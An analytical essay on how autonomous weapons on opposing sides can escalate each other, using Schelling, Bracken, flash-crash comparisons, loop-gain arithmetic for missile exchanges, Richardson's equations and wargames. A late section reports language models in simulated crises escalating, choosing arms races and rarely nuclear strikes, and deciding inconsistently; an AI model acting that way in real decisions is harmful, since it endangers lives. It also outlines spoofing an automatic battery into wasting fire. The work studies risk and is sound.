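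The build-up does appear if fear changes how likely each person is to shoot. A nervous householder is more likely to fire, and the burglar sees this and becomes nervous too, which frightens the householder more. Schelling wanted an example that didn't depend on nervousness, so he used warning systems. A warning system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking plane. For a given budget, adjusting it to reduce one error increases the other. A side that expects an attack will accept weaker evidence of one, which raises its chance of launching by mistake. Its opponent is then in more danger and adjusts its own system in the same direction. Depending on the numbers, these adjustments either level off or keep escalating.

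The warning-system model fits autonomous weapons well because their software also needs a threshold for deciding that something is hostile. If the battery's owners lower the threshold from 95 per cent confidence to 80 during a crisis, the battery will detect more real attacks but also lock on to more innocent ships. The frigate's owners will notice the extra lock-ons and may lower their own threshold.

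Schelling also found that a side can gain by making itself less able to surprise its opponent, or even by paying to improve the opponent's warning system. He compares the two sides to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on their shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one. A rater who looked only at one side's forces would record paying for the opponent's warning system as a loss. The analysis assumes that each side knows the other's risk of error or can observe how its warning system behaves, but secretive armed forces seldom know this about each other.

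### Bracken's interlocking alerts

The Yale political scientist Paul Bracken applied similar reasoning to real organisations in a 1983 book on nuclear command and control. His later Cold War essay, *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces*, described American and Soviet strategic forces as having in some respects combined into "a single gigantic nuclear system". When one side made a threatening move, the other side's sensors detected it almost at once. Commanders there might not know what the move meant, but they had to take precautions in case it was serious, and the first side's sensors then detected those precautions.

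Bracken's model was the outbreak of war in 1914. In his account, the decision to mobilise set off the chain of alerts, not the assassination in Sarajevo, and each army's mobilisation led others to mobilise. The alerts moved the countries towards war, with no means of moving them back. He stressed that there were no accidents in the usual sense, because everything functioned as planned. A reviewer of his book in The New York Review of Books estimated that plans which took two or three days to unfold in 1914 might take as little as 20 minutes with nuclear forces. Historians still dispute how far some leaders in 1914 wanted war or knowingly risked it, so the example is weaker evidence of an unwanted spiral than Bracken suggested.

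An internal error on one side can trigger real military preparations that the other side observes. In 1980 a failed 46-cent computer chip produced a false warning of an attack on American forces. Crews prepared about a hundred B-52 bombers for take-off, and the airborne command post of the US commander in the Pacific took off from Hawaii. Soviet sensors could in principle have detected these preparations. Bracken reports that American commands safely handled some 1,500 false alarms from 1979 to 1982. He thought that layers of checks made war from a single fault very unlikely in peacetime, but that an alert would remove many of those checks.

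Bracken also described a complete exchange between the two sides. In April 1978, two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the American east coast, where they could have attacked bomber bases and Washington with very little warning. The United States raised the alert level at several bomber bases and moved aircraft to other airfields to show that it had noticed. The Soviet side apparently detected this almost at once, and the submarines soon returned to their usual positions. Bracken thought the exchange went no further because each side made only a few moves and could see that the rest of the other's forces were quiet. In a crisis, with many units moving together, either side might have read the dispersal of bombers as preparation for an attack.

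In *NC3 in a Multipolar Nuclear World* (2019), Bracken no longer thought that considering two sides was enough. He counted at least 18 countries involved in nuclear command or closely related work, and wrote that nobody yet knew how their systems would behave together. A third country could also launch an anonymous cyber attack that two others blame on each other. A rater who draws the boundary around two forces should therefore write down which outsiders could trigger them.

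### From alerts to autonomous weapons

In 1978 people decided to move the submarines and the bombers. Altmann, a physicist, and Sauer, a political scientist, considered what would happen if software made such decisions for swarms of armed drones facing each other at close range during a political crisis. A swarm that waited for a human might lose, so the software would have to react to signs of attack within a fraction of a second. The swarm might then mistake the sun's glint for a rocket flame and fire before the other side could destroy it. Altmann and Sauer favour a ban on autonomous weapons, but their argument does not depend on this view, only on each side believing that delay would be fatal.

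Armed forces have a reason to create that situation even if they dislike it. In 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, said that the United States would delegate lethal decisions to machines only for tasks that happen faster than humans can react. According to Altmann and Sauer, he also conceded that a competitor more willing to delegate might force the country to reconsider. This is the same loop on a slower timescale, with each side's engineers responding to the other's designs over years. Under the Pentagon's 2026 targeting doctrine, AI is expected to initiate some actions while humans monitor, which suggests that the question of whether to reconsider has become more pressing.

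Nathan Leys, then a law student, was more concerned with what a force knows about its own weapons. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018), he argued that a side cannot be certain when its own weapons might fire first. They might malfunction, or their software might adopt a strategy of striking early that no commander had foreseen. He compared this to AlphaGo, the Go program, which played against itself and developed strategies that experts found utterly foreign, even though Go, unlike war, has fixed rules and a fully visible board.

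In one of his invented scenarios, an autonomous American aircraft classifies the radar of an autonomous Chinese air defence system as hostile and fires first. The clash destroys both machines, along with the records that might have explained it. War follows, and communications satellites are knocked out early. Two weeks later the countries agree to a ceasefire, but an American robot submarine has been out of contact since the satellites went down. Its owners cannot tell it that its orders have changed, so it correctly follows the old ones and sinks a Chinese cruiser.

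### Mapping the flash crash onto war

*A Million Mistakes a Second* (Paul Scharre, Foreign Policy, 2018) warns of a "flash war" without the safeguards that markets have. Some parts of the comparison between war and the flash crash fit much better than others, so it is more useful to consider each part separately.

| Item | In the market | Between two armed forces | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Programs that buy and sell | Software that identifies threats and fires | Good: both can act without waiting for a person |
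| Order | A commitment to buy or sell | A launch, a lock-on or a change of position | Partial: the other side must guess what a military move means |
| Price | Nearly the same number for everyone | Each side's private estimate of the danger | Poor |
| Speed | Orders and trades both take a fraction of a second | Software decides quickly, but missiles and ships take time to arrive | Partial |
| Secrecy | Firms hide their trading rules | Forces hide their rules, positions and weapons | Good, and secrecy in war goes further |
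| Manipulation | False orders, which US law forbids | Decoys and false signals, which are a normal part of war | Good, with fewer restraints |
| Halt | An exchange stops trading | Nobody can stop both sides | None |

The entries on secrecy and manipulation reinforce each other. Scharre notes that competitors do not share their algorithms, which makes surprises more likely. But if an opponent works out how a system will react, it can exploit the reaction, a tactic he calls behavioural hacking. An enemy who learned that the battery fires at any ship that locks on could put a cheap radar on an old hull and make the battery use up its ammunition. If the enemy put the radar on a third country's ship instead, the battery's fire could start a war with that country.

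### Differences that could slow an exchange

Physical distance is one difference between markets and war that is reassuring, though less so than it first appears. A bomber may take several hours to reach its target and a ballistic missile 10 to 30 minutes, and during past false alarms, according to Altmann and Sauer, people used that time to check the warning and hold back. But travel time helps only if the other side waits before firing back. If the frigate is 30 kilometres away and the battery's missiles fly at 300 metres a second, the first arrives after 100 seconds. By then the frigate has fired back, after 6 seconds, and the battery can have launched all 16 missiles, which takes 75. Swarms a few hundred metres apart have almost no travel time between them.

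Ammunition also runs out. In the flash crash, high-frequency firms could sell each other the same contracts repeatedly, but the battery can fire each missile only once, so an automatic exchange with the frigate would probably end within two minutes. This limits the size of the exchange, but it can make firing first more tempting, since a missile that the enemy destroys in its launcher is wasted. Commanders who run out of ammunition may also turn to larger weapons.

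The most important check on escalation may be a person who refuses to act. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. The submarine had been out of contact with Soviet command for two days, the temperature inside had reached 45°C, and some of the crew thought the Americans were trying to sink them. Leys recounts in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* that the officers had authority to use nuclear torpedoes without asking Moscow, and that the Americans did not know the submarine carried them. The second-in-command, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to consent to a launch, which under Soviet rules was enough to prevent it.

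In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve more than five and reported a malfunction. He was right; satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. Scharre cautions that nobody knows what Petrov's superiors would have done if he had reported an attack. Stories like this are also famous because they ended well. People close to a weapon can make an exchange worse, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did in 1988.

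Even so, human hesitation can spread disruption through a market, but it usually stops escalation between two forces. When share dealers switched off their systems in 2010, they removed buyers, and prices fell further. If the frigate's captain declines to lock on, the battery has no lock-on to respond to.

Losing machines may also put less pressure on leaders than losing people. Leys contrasts the American outcry in January 2016, when Iran detained ten US sailors, with the muted reaction that December, when China seized a US Navy underwater drone. A government could use an opponent's claim that its weapon had malfunctioned, true or not, as an excuse not to retaliate. But leaders might send unmanned patrols where they would not risk pilots. Leys concludes that autonomous weapons may make clashes over disputed territory more frequent but less dangerous.

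### Differences that make it worse

Some participants in a market can profit by helping to end a crash. When a sound company's shares fall to half their usual price, somebody will eventually want to buy them, which pushes the price back up. Armed forces have no similar incentive to absorb missiles. All traders can also see from the price when things have returned to normal, while two armed forces have only their own estimates of the danger. One may think the fighting is over while the other expects another salvo.

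Markets also have regulators. On 6 May 2010 the exchange in Chicago could pause everyone's trading at once, even for firms that wanted to continue. Scharre observes that war has no arbiter to call "time out". The battery's owners could install their own circuit breaker, perhaps a rule that the battery stops after two launches. But the frigate could keep firing, so the owners would be reluctant to use the circuit breaker unless they expected the frigate to stop too.

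Damage in a market is also easier to undo. After the flash crash, the exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades. In 2011 the pricing programs of two Amazon booksellers reacted to each other until they had raised the price of a biology textbook to $23.7 million. Altmann and Sauer note that this did no harm because nobody bought the book and one of the sellers eventually stepped in. If the battery's four missiles hit the frigate, the deaths can't be undone, and they give both governments new reasons to fight, so the conflict can continue at human speed after every machine has stopped.

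These differences suggest that a runaway military exchange would be shorter than the flash crash but much harder to recover from. The crash is still good evidence that secret, fast-reacting programs can form a loop their owners did not plan. But we cannot use it to estimate how often armed forces would do the same, because the factors that matter most, such as the enemy's rules and people's willingness to wait, have no close equivalent in the market.

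### Why neither side can test the whole

The battery's engineers can test it against a model of the frigate, but they have to guess at the frigate's software. Altmann and Sauer think that no state would allow the inspections that could improve this guess, and that inspection would prove little anyway, since the owner could change the software back within minutes.

Publishing the rules would help the two sides predict each other but would also expose them to attack. Leys argues that a perfectly predictable weapon would be vulnerable to a more adaptable opponent, so forces have a reason to keep theirs somewhat unpredictable. Lessons from one encounter may not apply to the next, because both sides keep replacing their systems. Watching the enemy in peacetime does not solve the problem either, because a force may keep its wartime settings switched off until it needs them.

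Each side can still learn something useful by testing alone. The battery's testers could discover that it fires on a lock-on without any other evidence, and recommend changing that. They could also run it against a hundred imagined frigates of varying aggressiveness and look for rules that produce bad results against many of them. But they could not establish that the battery and the actual frigate would be safe together.

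This means harm can occur even when both networks work exactly as designed. A strict reader of Perrow could refuse to call the exchange in the strait a system accident, because that term requires several failures to interact and the exchange contained none. Perrow's chart still applies, since its axes measure hidden interactions and speed, whether or not the trouble begins with a broken part. Leveson's broader definition of an accident covers the case.

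Some governments may want part of the risk. Schelling described the "threat that leaves something to chance", in which a country gains influence because a confrontation might get out of hand despite everyone's efforts. A government that adopts an automatic response for this reason intends to create the danger, though it hasn't planned the particular war that might follow. A rater should ask whether the coupling between the two sides' forces is deliberate, because engineers can correct a mistake, but a policy will last as long as leaders think it useful.

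### Placing the two-sided system on the chart

The scoring questions used for the battery and its network also apply to the battery and the frigate together, with both in automatic mode.

| Indicator | Answer for both sides together |
|---|---|
| Shared components | None by design, but both watch the same water, weather and civilian ships |
| Hidden feedback | This is the main connection: each side's precautions trigger the other's |
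| Indirect readings | Each side infers intentions from movements and radar signals |
| Delay tolerance | Low: a side that waits may lose its weapons |
| Fixed sequence | Each side fixes its own steps, and nobody controls the combined order |
| Substitutes | If one side's operator fails to stop, the other side cannot do it for them |
| Spare time | 6 seconds between launch and reply, 20 for an operator to intervene |

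On this evidence, the two-sided system belongs in the top right corner, further towards complexity than the 40-battery network. An investigator with enough authority could in principle trace a false track through the network, but nobody on either side can inspect more than half of the two-sided system. Its coupling is at least as tight as the network's, since stopping it safely requires two operators to act when they cannot talk to each other.

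The vertical position depends heavily on the less automated side. If the frigate's captain must approve each lock-on and each launch, has independent information and normally takes a minute, every round of the exchange lasts longer than the operator's 20 seconds. The pair then moves down towards the middle of the chart but stays complex. Tension between the countries moves it back up because, as Bracken observed of nuclear forces, going on alert removes some of the checks that normally dampen a reaction. As with a single network, the score should describe the forces when they are most tightly coupled. The rater should also give a range, since half of the answers about a real opponent will be estimates.

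### What the sceptics can say

Altmann and Sauer, Scharre, and Leys support their warnings with examples from markets, a bookshop, nuclear false alarms and imagined crises, not with a recorded exchange between two autonomous forces. A sceptic could therefore accept the mechanism and still doubt that it matters. Leys acknowledged in 2018 that historical data on the effects of such weapons were lacking, and that critics had a legitimate worry about mistaking projections for data. He replied that defence planners must always make predictions, and that waiting for the weapons to mature would be riskier. His reply justifies studying the problem, but it does not show that a flash war is likely.

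The nearest historical cases match the events in the strait only in part. In 1978 the reactions died down after one round, and in 1962 an officer ended the chain before a launch. The most automated case happened within one coalition. In March 2003, the day after the Tornado shootdown, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired and destroyed the radar. Nobody died, and Scharre treats this as a near miss. It closely resembles the first steps in the strait because a machine's lock-on provoked a shot, but a person fired that shot and the battery did not shoot back. The events of 1914 went through many more rounds, but only as fast as telegrams and trains allowed.

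To a sceptic, this record suggests that real exchanges tend to fade because people, distance and caution interrupt them. A defender of the theory would reply that people were present in all of these cases and would be absent from an exchange between autonomous weapons. Both readings fit the evidence, because none of the cases involved two opposing forces that were both free to fire without human approval.

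The lack of a documented disaster would be stronger evidence of safety if we knew how many encounters could have led to one. Suppose two automated forces had met 300 times, independently and under similar conditions, without a runaway exchange. That would be fairly strong evidence against a rate above 1 in 100, since at that rate the chance of 300 safe encounters is about 5 per cent. It would not rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000. If nearly all the encounters took place in peacetime, with the weapons on restrictive settings, they would provide very little evidence about the risk once both sides removed the restrictions.

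## Calculating the feedback between opposing forces

Whether an exchange between two automated forces grows or fades depends on how strongly each side responds to the other. The basic calculation multiplies the two responses. A clear public example is the two Amazon booksellers whose pricing programs drove up the price of a biology textbook in 2011.

### Two pricing rules

The book, *The Making of a Fly*, was out of print, and both sellers offered a new copy. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. The biologist Michael Eisen, in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, followed the prices and worked out both rules. Once a day the first seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the second seller's, just low enough to undercut it. Hours later the second seller's program raised its price to 1.270589 times the first's. Eisen guessed that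 the second seller did not own the book and needed the margin to buy a copy elsewhere if anyone ordered one.

Suppose the second seller charges $100. The first then charges $99.83, and the second raises its price to 99.83 × 1.270589 = $126.84. Each daily cycle multiplies the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268. This product is the loop gain, the factor by which an action grows or shrinks after both sides react once. An action grows if the loop gain is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. At 1.268, a price doubles about every three days, so under these two rules it would take about 51 days to rise from $134.97 to the peak of $23,698,655.93.

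The first seller undercut the second every time. Anyone who inspected the first seller's program alone would have concluded that it held prices down. To stop the growth, the first seller would have had to charge less than 1 ÷ 1.270589, or about 79 per cent, of the second seller's price.

The day after the peak, the first seller's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because somebody had noticed. The second seller's price soon fell to $134.97, the same multiple of the first seller's price as before. One seller could therefore reset both prices alone, but this did not change the gain. If both rules had stayed in force, the climb would have started again.

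### The same calculation with missiles

Let side A be the country with 40 coastal batteries and 640 missiles, and side B an opposing fleet with automatic defences. One of A's batteries makes 4 mistaken launches at B's ships before its operator stops it. On average, B's software responds to each of A's launches with 0.8 launches, and A's batteries respond to each of B's with 1.5. A round trip, from one burst by A to the next, takes 30 seconds. The figures are invented and include only launches that the other side treats as attacks.

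The loop gain is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, so each of A's bursts is 20 per cent larger than the last.

| Time | A launches | B replies with | A's total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 4 | 3.2 | 4 |
| 30 seconds | 4.8 | 3.8 | 8.8 |
| 1 minute | 5.8 | 4.6 | 14.6 |
| 5 minutes | 24.8 | 19.8 | 129 |
| 9 minutes | 106 | 85 | 619 |
| 9.5 minutes | The last 21 | 17 | 640 |

The fractions are averages. After n round trips, A's burst is 4 × 1.2^n, and its total is 4 × (1.2^(n+1) − 1) ÷ 0.2. The total passes 640 at n = 19, after 19 × 30 = 570 seconds, or 9.5 minutes. By then B has fired about 512 missiles.

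A's operators would have trouble knowing when to stop. The first four launches were a mistake, and an operator stopped them after 20 seconds. By the next round, however, B is firing real missiles, and returning fire looks correct to everyone on A's side.

If A answers each of B's launches with 1.1 instead of 1.5, the gain falls to 0.88 and the exchange fades. A's total approaches 4 ÷ (1 − 0.88), or about 33 launches, which is still more than eight times the original mistake. A's bursts take five and a half minutes to fall below one missile.

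With B's reaction fixed at 0.8, small changes in A's reaction have very different results:

| A's launches per launch by B | Loop gain | Result for A |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 20 launches in total |
| 1.1 | 0.88 | 33 launches |
| 1.2 | 0.96 | 100 launches |
| 1.3 | 1.04 | All 640, in about 25 minutes |
| 1.5 | 1.20 | All 640, in 9.5 minutes |
| 2.0 | 1.60 | All 640, in 4.5 minutes |

The outcome changes from 100 launches to the whole stock as A's reaction rises from 1.2 to 1.3, so an assessor who measured that reaction to the nearest tenth could still predict the wrong outcome.

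### What each side can know

B fires fewer missiles than it receives in every round, and its government could truthfully say that it has always shown restraint. The exchange still grows because A's factor of 1.5 multiplied by B's 0.8 is 1.2, which is greater than 1. If A changes nothing, the exchange will fade only if B answers each missile with fewer than 1 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.67, of its own.

A and B may each know their own factor from tests, but neither knows the product. They can avoid the problem if each keeps its own factor below 1, because the product will then also be below 1. Each side can check its own factor without learning anything about the other, but it has no assurance that the other side is doing the same.

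A could also try to estimate B's factor during the exchange, but the first rounds would provide very little information because the number of missiles B fires will vary. Suppose this number follows a Poisson distribution, which statisticians use for counts of independent events, with an average of 3.2. There is then a 38 per cent chance that B answers the first burst with two missiles or fewer. In that case, A would estimate B's factor at 0.5 or less and the gain at 0.75 or less, and would expect the exchange to fade even though the true gain was 1.2.

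### Richardson's equations

The British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson described a slower version of this loop in his work on the causes of war. His model covers two countries that each arm in response to the other:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two countries' levels of arms, or their spending on arms, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those levels change over time, t. The numbers k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, while a and b measure how strongly the cost of its own arms holds each country back. The constants g and h stand for hostility that does not depend on either country's arms.

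The two countries settle at a stable balance if ab > kl, which means that restraint outweighs reaction. If y rises by one unit and stays there, x eventually rises by k/a, because at that level the extra cost cancels the extra fear. If x rises by one unit and stays there, y eventually rises by l/b. The loop gain is the product of these two responses, kl/(ab), which is below 1 exactly when ab > kl.

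One country can overreact without causing a spiral if the other is restrained enough. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (Faria and Martynyuk, 2026) gives an example with a = 2, k = 3, l = 0.25 and b = 1. The first country's reaction is 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5, the same as A's in the missile exchange. The second country's is 0.25 ÷ 1 = 0.25, so the gain is 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.375 and the race settles down.

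Richardson thought that people follow "their traditions, which are fixed, and their instincts, which are mechanical". That is questionable for a government, which can reverse its decisions, but it fits software with fixed rules rather well. His equations still cannot be applied directly to a missile exchange. They describe stocks of arms that build up over years, whereas a launch reduces the stock. The hostility terms also keep both countries armed even at a stable balance, while a missile exchange ends once the replies stop.

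### Delay

In the original equations each country responds at once to the present situation. Faria and Martynyuk make both countries respond to the levels of arms a time τ earlier, because intelligence work, political debate and factory construction all take time. Even if ab > kl, the balance is then stable only if

τ < π[(a + b) − √((a + b)² − 4(ab − kl))] ÷ [4(ab − kl)]

With the numbers in their example, ab − kl = 1.25 and the limit is π/5, or about 0.63. If the unit of time is a year, the two countries can tolerate a delay of about seven and a half months. An earlier analysis by Hill mistakenly put the limit three times as high, at nearly 23 months in this case.

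Beyond the limit, the countries overshoot the balance and swing back past it, like someone adjusting a shower that responds late. Faria and Martynyuk show that the swings can settle into a regular cycle if hostility levels off as arsenals grow. If hostility accelerates instead, there is no stable cycle near the balance, and they interpret this to mean that a technical failure or a provocation could start a runaway arms race.

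They conclude that beyond a certain reaction time peace is impossible, even if both sides want it. This seems to contradict the usual argument that slower reactions make war less likely. The difference arises because their model equally delays a country's reaction to its rival and its response to the cost of its own arms, so the country restrains itself based on old information. If only the reaction to the rival were delayed, the balance would remain stable for any length of delay as long as ab > kl.

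In the missile exchange, a longer round trip does not change the gain. If the round trip takes five minutes instead of 30 seconds, A still runs out of missiles, but after 95 minutes instead of 9.5, which gives people time to telephone each other. A delay in information about one's own side does more harm. Suppose A's headquarters plans to stop all its batteries at 50 launches but sees a count that is 45 seconds old. At a gain of 1.2, A will have launched 66 missiles by the time headquarters gives the order.

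Faria and Martynyuk did not fit the mathematical model to any country's record. Their interpretations of the results as types of crisis are plausible, but supporting them would require data on real reactions.

### Thresholds, ammunition and chance

Real forces also ignore some provocations, run out of missiles and behave unevenly, and each of these changes the calculation.

Suppose B ignores any burst of fewer than five missiles. The four wrong launches then get no reply, so no exchange begins, even though the gain for larger bursts is still 1.2. The threshold doesn't help if all 40 batteries share a false track, because A's first burst is then 160 missiles, as in the earlier network example. Even with the lower gain of 0.88, A would use up all 640 missiles in two and a half minutes. A gain below 1 makes each burst smaller than the last, but if the first is large enough, the stock runs out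 before the exchange dies down. The size of the first mistake, which depends on A's own network, can therefore matter as much as the gain.

Ammunition limits stop the exchange, and the smaller stock determines when. If B has only 200 missiles and the gain is 1.2, A fires its first 4 plus 1.5 for each of B's 200, or 304 in total. The exchange ends after about seven and a half minutes, when B has no missiles left and A has 336. An ammunition limit can also increase the gain before it ends the exchange, because B's factor would rise above 0.8 if the temptation to fire early led B's commander to send more missiles at the start.

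Hits also change the gain during the exchange. If the missiles take 100 seconds to arrive, as in the strait, A fires four bursts, about 21 missiles in total, before the first one lands. After that, the loss of launchers reduces the number of replies, but deaths may lead commanders to order more.

Chance matters most when the numbers are small. If the replies to each launch follow a Poisson distribution with the same averages, an exchange that starts with four launches has about a 54 per cent chance of dying out by itself, even with a gain of 1.2, because a few early launches may happen to draw no reply. An incident that ends after one or two rounds is therefore weak evidence that the gain was below 1. This weakens the sceptics' argument that real exchanges tend to fade, but it gives no reason to think the gain in those exchanges was above 1.

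### RAND's wargame

A wargame that the American research organisation RAND ran for its 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* gives some idea of how people would use such forces against each other. In the scenario, China had become the dominant power in its region, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All four had autonomous systems. Yuna Wong, the report's lead author, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the purpose was to explore whether a conflict can escalate at machine speed if countries make decisions that fast.

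The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese institution, published an account of the moves in the game. The United States and Japan held exercises with their ships' missile defences on fully autonomous settings, and China only watched. China's AI then directed a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players saw no point in this, and the blockade failed. China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship. When the allies sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their unmanned aircraft. The allies then sank a Chinese submarine with its crew on board, the first loss of life in the game. China answered with a full missile attack on the allied fleets, which withdrew after taking casualties. The American players said they would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers if the game had continued.

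Before the game, the researchers had speculated that robots might destroy each other without anyone caring. Wong said that the first human deaths "really raised the temperature". Each side's contribution to the loop gain therefore varied with the kind of loss. Players responded moderately to the loss of machines and much more forcefully to the loss of people, so an exchange that looks stable while only machines are fighting may become unstable once somebody dies.

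RAND found that the speed of the autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. The published moves are clearer evidence of two other causes: the allies failed to understand what a machine had decided, and players were willing to attack equipment with nobody on board. According to the Sasakawa account, the allies relied mainly on human decisions, so a person probably decided to sink the submarine. In the game, escalation was least likely when people made the decisions and machines did the fighting, and most likely when machines decided and people were in the line of fire. But the first arrangement left the allies responding to China's moves.

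War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* distinguishes exploratory games from analytic ones, which researchers design like experiments, with controlled variables and enough repetitions for statistical analysis. RAND called its report exploratory. A sequence of moves like this one can reveal a mechanism nobody had thought of, such as the confusion over the single destroyer, but not how often the mechanism would operate or whether the same players would have escalated as far without autonomous systems.

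### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can repeat a game much more cheaply if language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, replace the human players. Studies that do this test the models' advice or decisions in a written scenario. The models don't control a weapon's sensors or react within seconds.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues simulated eight countries over 14 days. In each run the same model played all eight, choosing actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models escalated in some way, often through arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. These runs come close to testing loop gain because each country's move can affect the others' next moves. However, eight copies of one model share the same tendencies, whereas real opponents would probably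 use different software.

*Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared models with human experts in a crisis scenario between the United States and China. The scenario included an AI weapon with an automatic-fire option, and later a misfire that caused Chinese casualties. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but differed significantly in particular actions and varied by model. Of these studies, this one comes closest to examining an accident with an autonomous weapon, but it measured how people and models respond to such an accident and did not test the weapon itself.

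A game about a conflict in the Taiwan Strait had a different result. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) compared a human-led version of the US National Security Council with an AI version. The humans consistently tried to raise the stakes and signal that they were willing to confront China directly, while the AI played defensively and tried to limit the confrontation. These results need not conflict with those of Rivera and colleagues, since the models, instructions and roles were different, but they do show that AI systems don't have a single tendency to escalate.

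Even one model may react inconsistently. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked models for free-form responses to a military crisis and found that responses to the same situation often differed in meaning. A force that relied on such a model would have a range of possible reactions, so an assessor would need to know how often strong reactions occurred as well as the average reaction.

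Studies from 2026 examine newer models and nuclear decisions. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reported sophisticated reasoning by frontier models in simulated nuclear crises, and *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers arms control as well as escalation. Better reasoning could lower the gain if it helps a model identify an opponent's mistake, but it could raise the gain if it leads the model to select firing first as the best strategy.

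The records of these games could be more useful than their overall scores. A researcher could rate the severity of every move and measure how strongly each model responded to an opponent's move of a given severity. The researcher could then use those responses to calculate the gain for each pair of models and test whether it predicted which games kept escalating. The result would still apply only to decisions in a written game.

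### Quantities without measurements

For real autonomous forces, there are no published measurements of the numbers this calculation needs.

| Quantity | Nearest evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Launches per launch by the other side | A force can test its own rules on a range | The opponent's figure, and either side's figure in wartime |
| Change in that reaction after deaths | RAND's wargame | Repeated games or real cases |
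| Smallest burst that draws a reply | Rules of engagement, which are usually secret | The settings that each side would use in a crisis |
| Round-trip time | The speed of individual sensors and launchers | A timed exchange between two opposing systems |
| Share of moves that the other side detects and reads correctly | Nuclear false alarms and friendly-fire inquiries | A count that includes the encounters that ended quietly |

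The problem extends beyond weapons. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact, and they list feedback loops among the resulting dangers. Testing one force in isolation can measure at most one of the two factors in the product.

An assessor who can measure only one of the two factors can still estimate a range for the gain. Suppose A's testers measure their own reaction at 1.5 and believe that B's lies between 0.5 and 0.9. The gain is then between 0.75 and 1.35. At the lower end, four wrong launches grow to 16 in total, and at the upper end A fires all 640 missiles in six and a half minutes. The assessor should report both results, along with the value of 0.67 for B's reaction, above which the exchange would grow. Lowering A's own reaction to 1.1 would reduce the range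 to between 0.55 and 0.99. The exchange would then fade at any gain in the range, although at 0.99 A would still fire about 400 missiles first.

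## Matching the unit to the decision

An assessor who has found a danger still has to find out who can control it. For example, only someone with the right authority can lower side A's reaction from 1.5 launches to 1.1. The battery's contractor can change how the battery responds to a lock-on, and a joint commander can limit how many batteries respond at once, but neither can impose such changes on the opposing fleet.

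Sometimes a danger is visible in one unit but can be fixed in another. An assessor has to analyse both sides to see how the battery and the frigate provoke each other, but the battery's programme manager could break that chain by deleting the rule that makes the battery fire in response to a lock-on. The assessor should therefore start from the loss when drawing the boundary, then assign each dangerous interaction to the lowest authority that can stop it.

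| Unit | Who can act | Evidence they can obtain | Controls they hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weapon | Programme manager, legal reviewer | Designs, test results, the contractor's list of known faults | Magazine size, launch interval, time limits, conditions on approval |
| One side's network | Joint commander, defence ministry | Logs from several services, joint exercises, counts of wrong tracks | Limits on shared tracks and launch rates, orders to stop, contracts |
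| Both sides | Governments together | Each other's visible behaviour, and whatever each chooses to disclose | Rules for encounters, agreed pauses, hotlines |

### The programme manager and the legal reviewer

A programme manager can build limits into the weapon. If the battery launched every 25 seconds instead of every 5, an operator who needs 20 seconds to stop it could do so after one wrong launch instead of four. But it would need 375 seconds instead of 75 to fire all 16 missiles at a real invasion fleet. A time limit would hamper the defence less. If the battery left automatic mode unless the operator pressed a button every 30 seconds, it could fire at most 6 missiles after the operator walked away. A legal reviewer cannot redesign the battery but can attach conditions to its approval, such as a ban on automatic mode near a ferry route.

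Both can misread good test results. Scharre warns that a tested error rate of 1 in 10,000 sounds safe to people who are not used to rare events. With the 2.46 million encounters assumed earlier for the Patriot, that rate would mean about 246 wrong engagements. Confirming such a rate is also hard, because it takes about 30,000 independent trials without a mistake to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 1 in 10,000.

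Estimates can also depend on who makes them. After NASA lost the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that its working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. NASA lost *Columbia* fewer than 100 missions after *Challenger*, which fits the engineers' estimate much better. A legal reviewer should therefore ask engineers as well as managers for their estimates.

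The US Navy's submarines show what one owner can achieve. According to testimony that Scharre quotes, the navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. After the last of these, the *Thresher*, it began a programme called SUBSAFE that covers design, materials, construction and testing. In the next 40 years the navy lost one submarine, which SUBSAFE had not certified. Other improvements in those decades may explain part of the drop. Scharre thinks it would be effectively impossible to apply the same standards to all autonomous weapons across many services and countries, but it is more realistic for one manager to apply them to the one type of battery they are responsible for.

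### The joint commander and the defence ministry

A joint commander can see mistakes that no single battery's crew would notice, provided someone counts every wrong track, including those that did not lead to a launch. The commander can then limit which tracks the batteries accept, for instance by having them reject any that relies on a single source or is more than 15 seconds old. A ship at 20 knots moves about 150 metres in that time.

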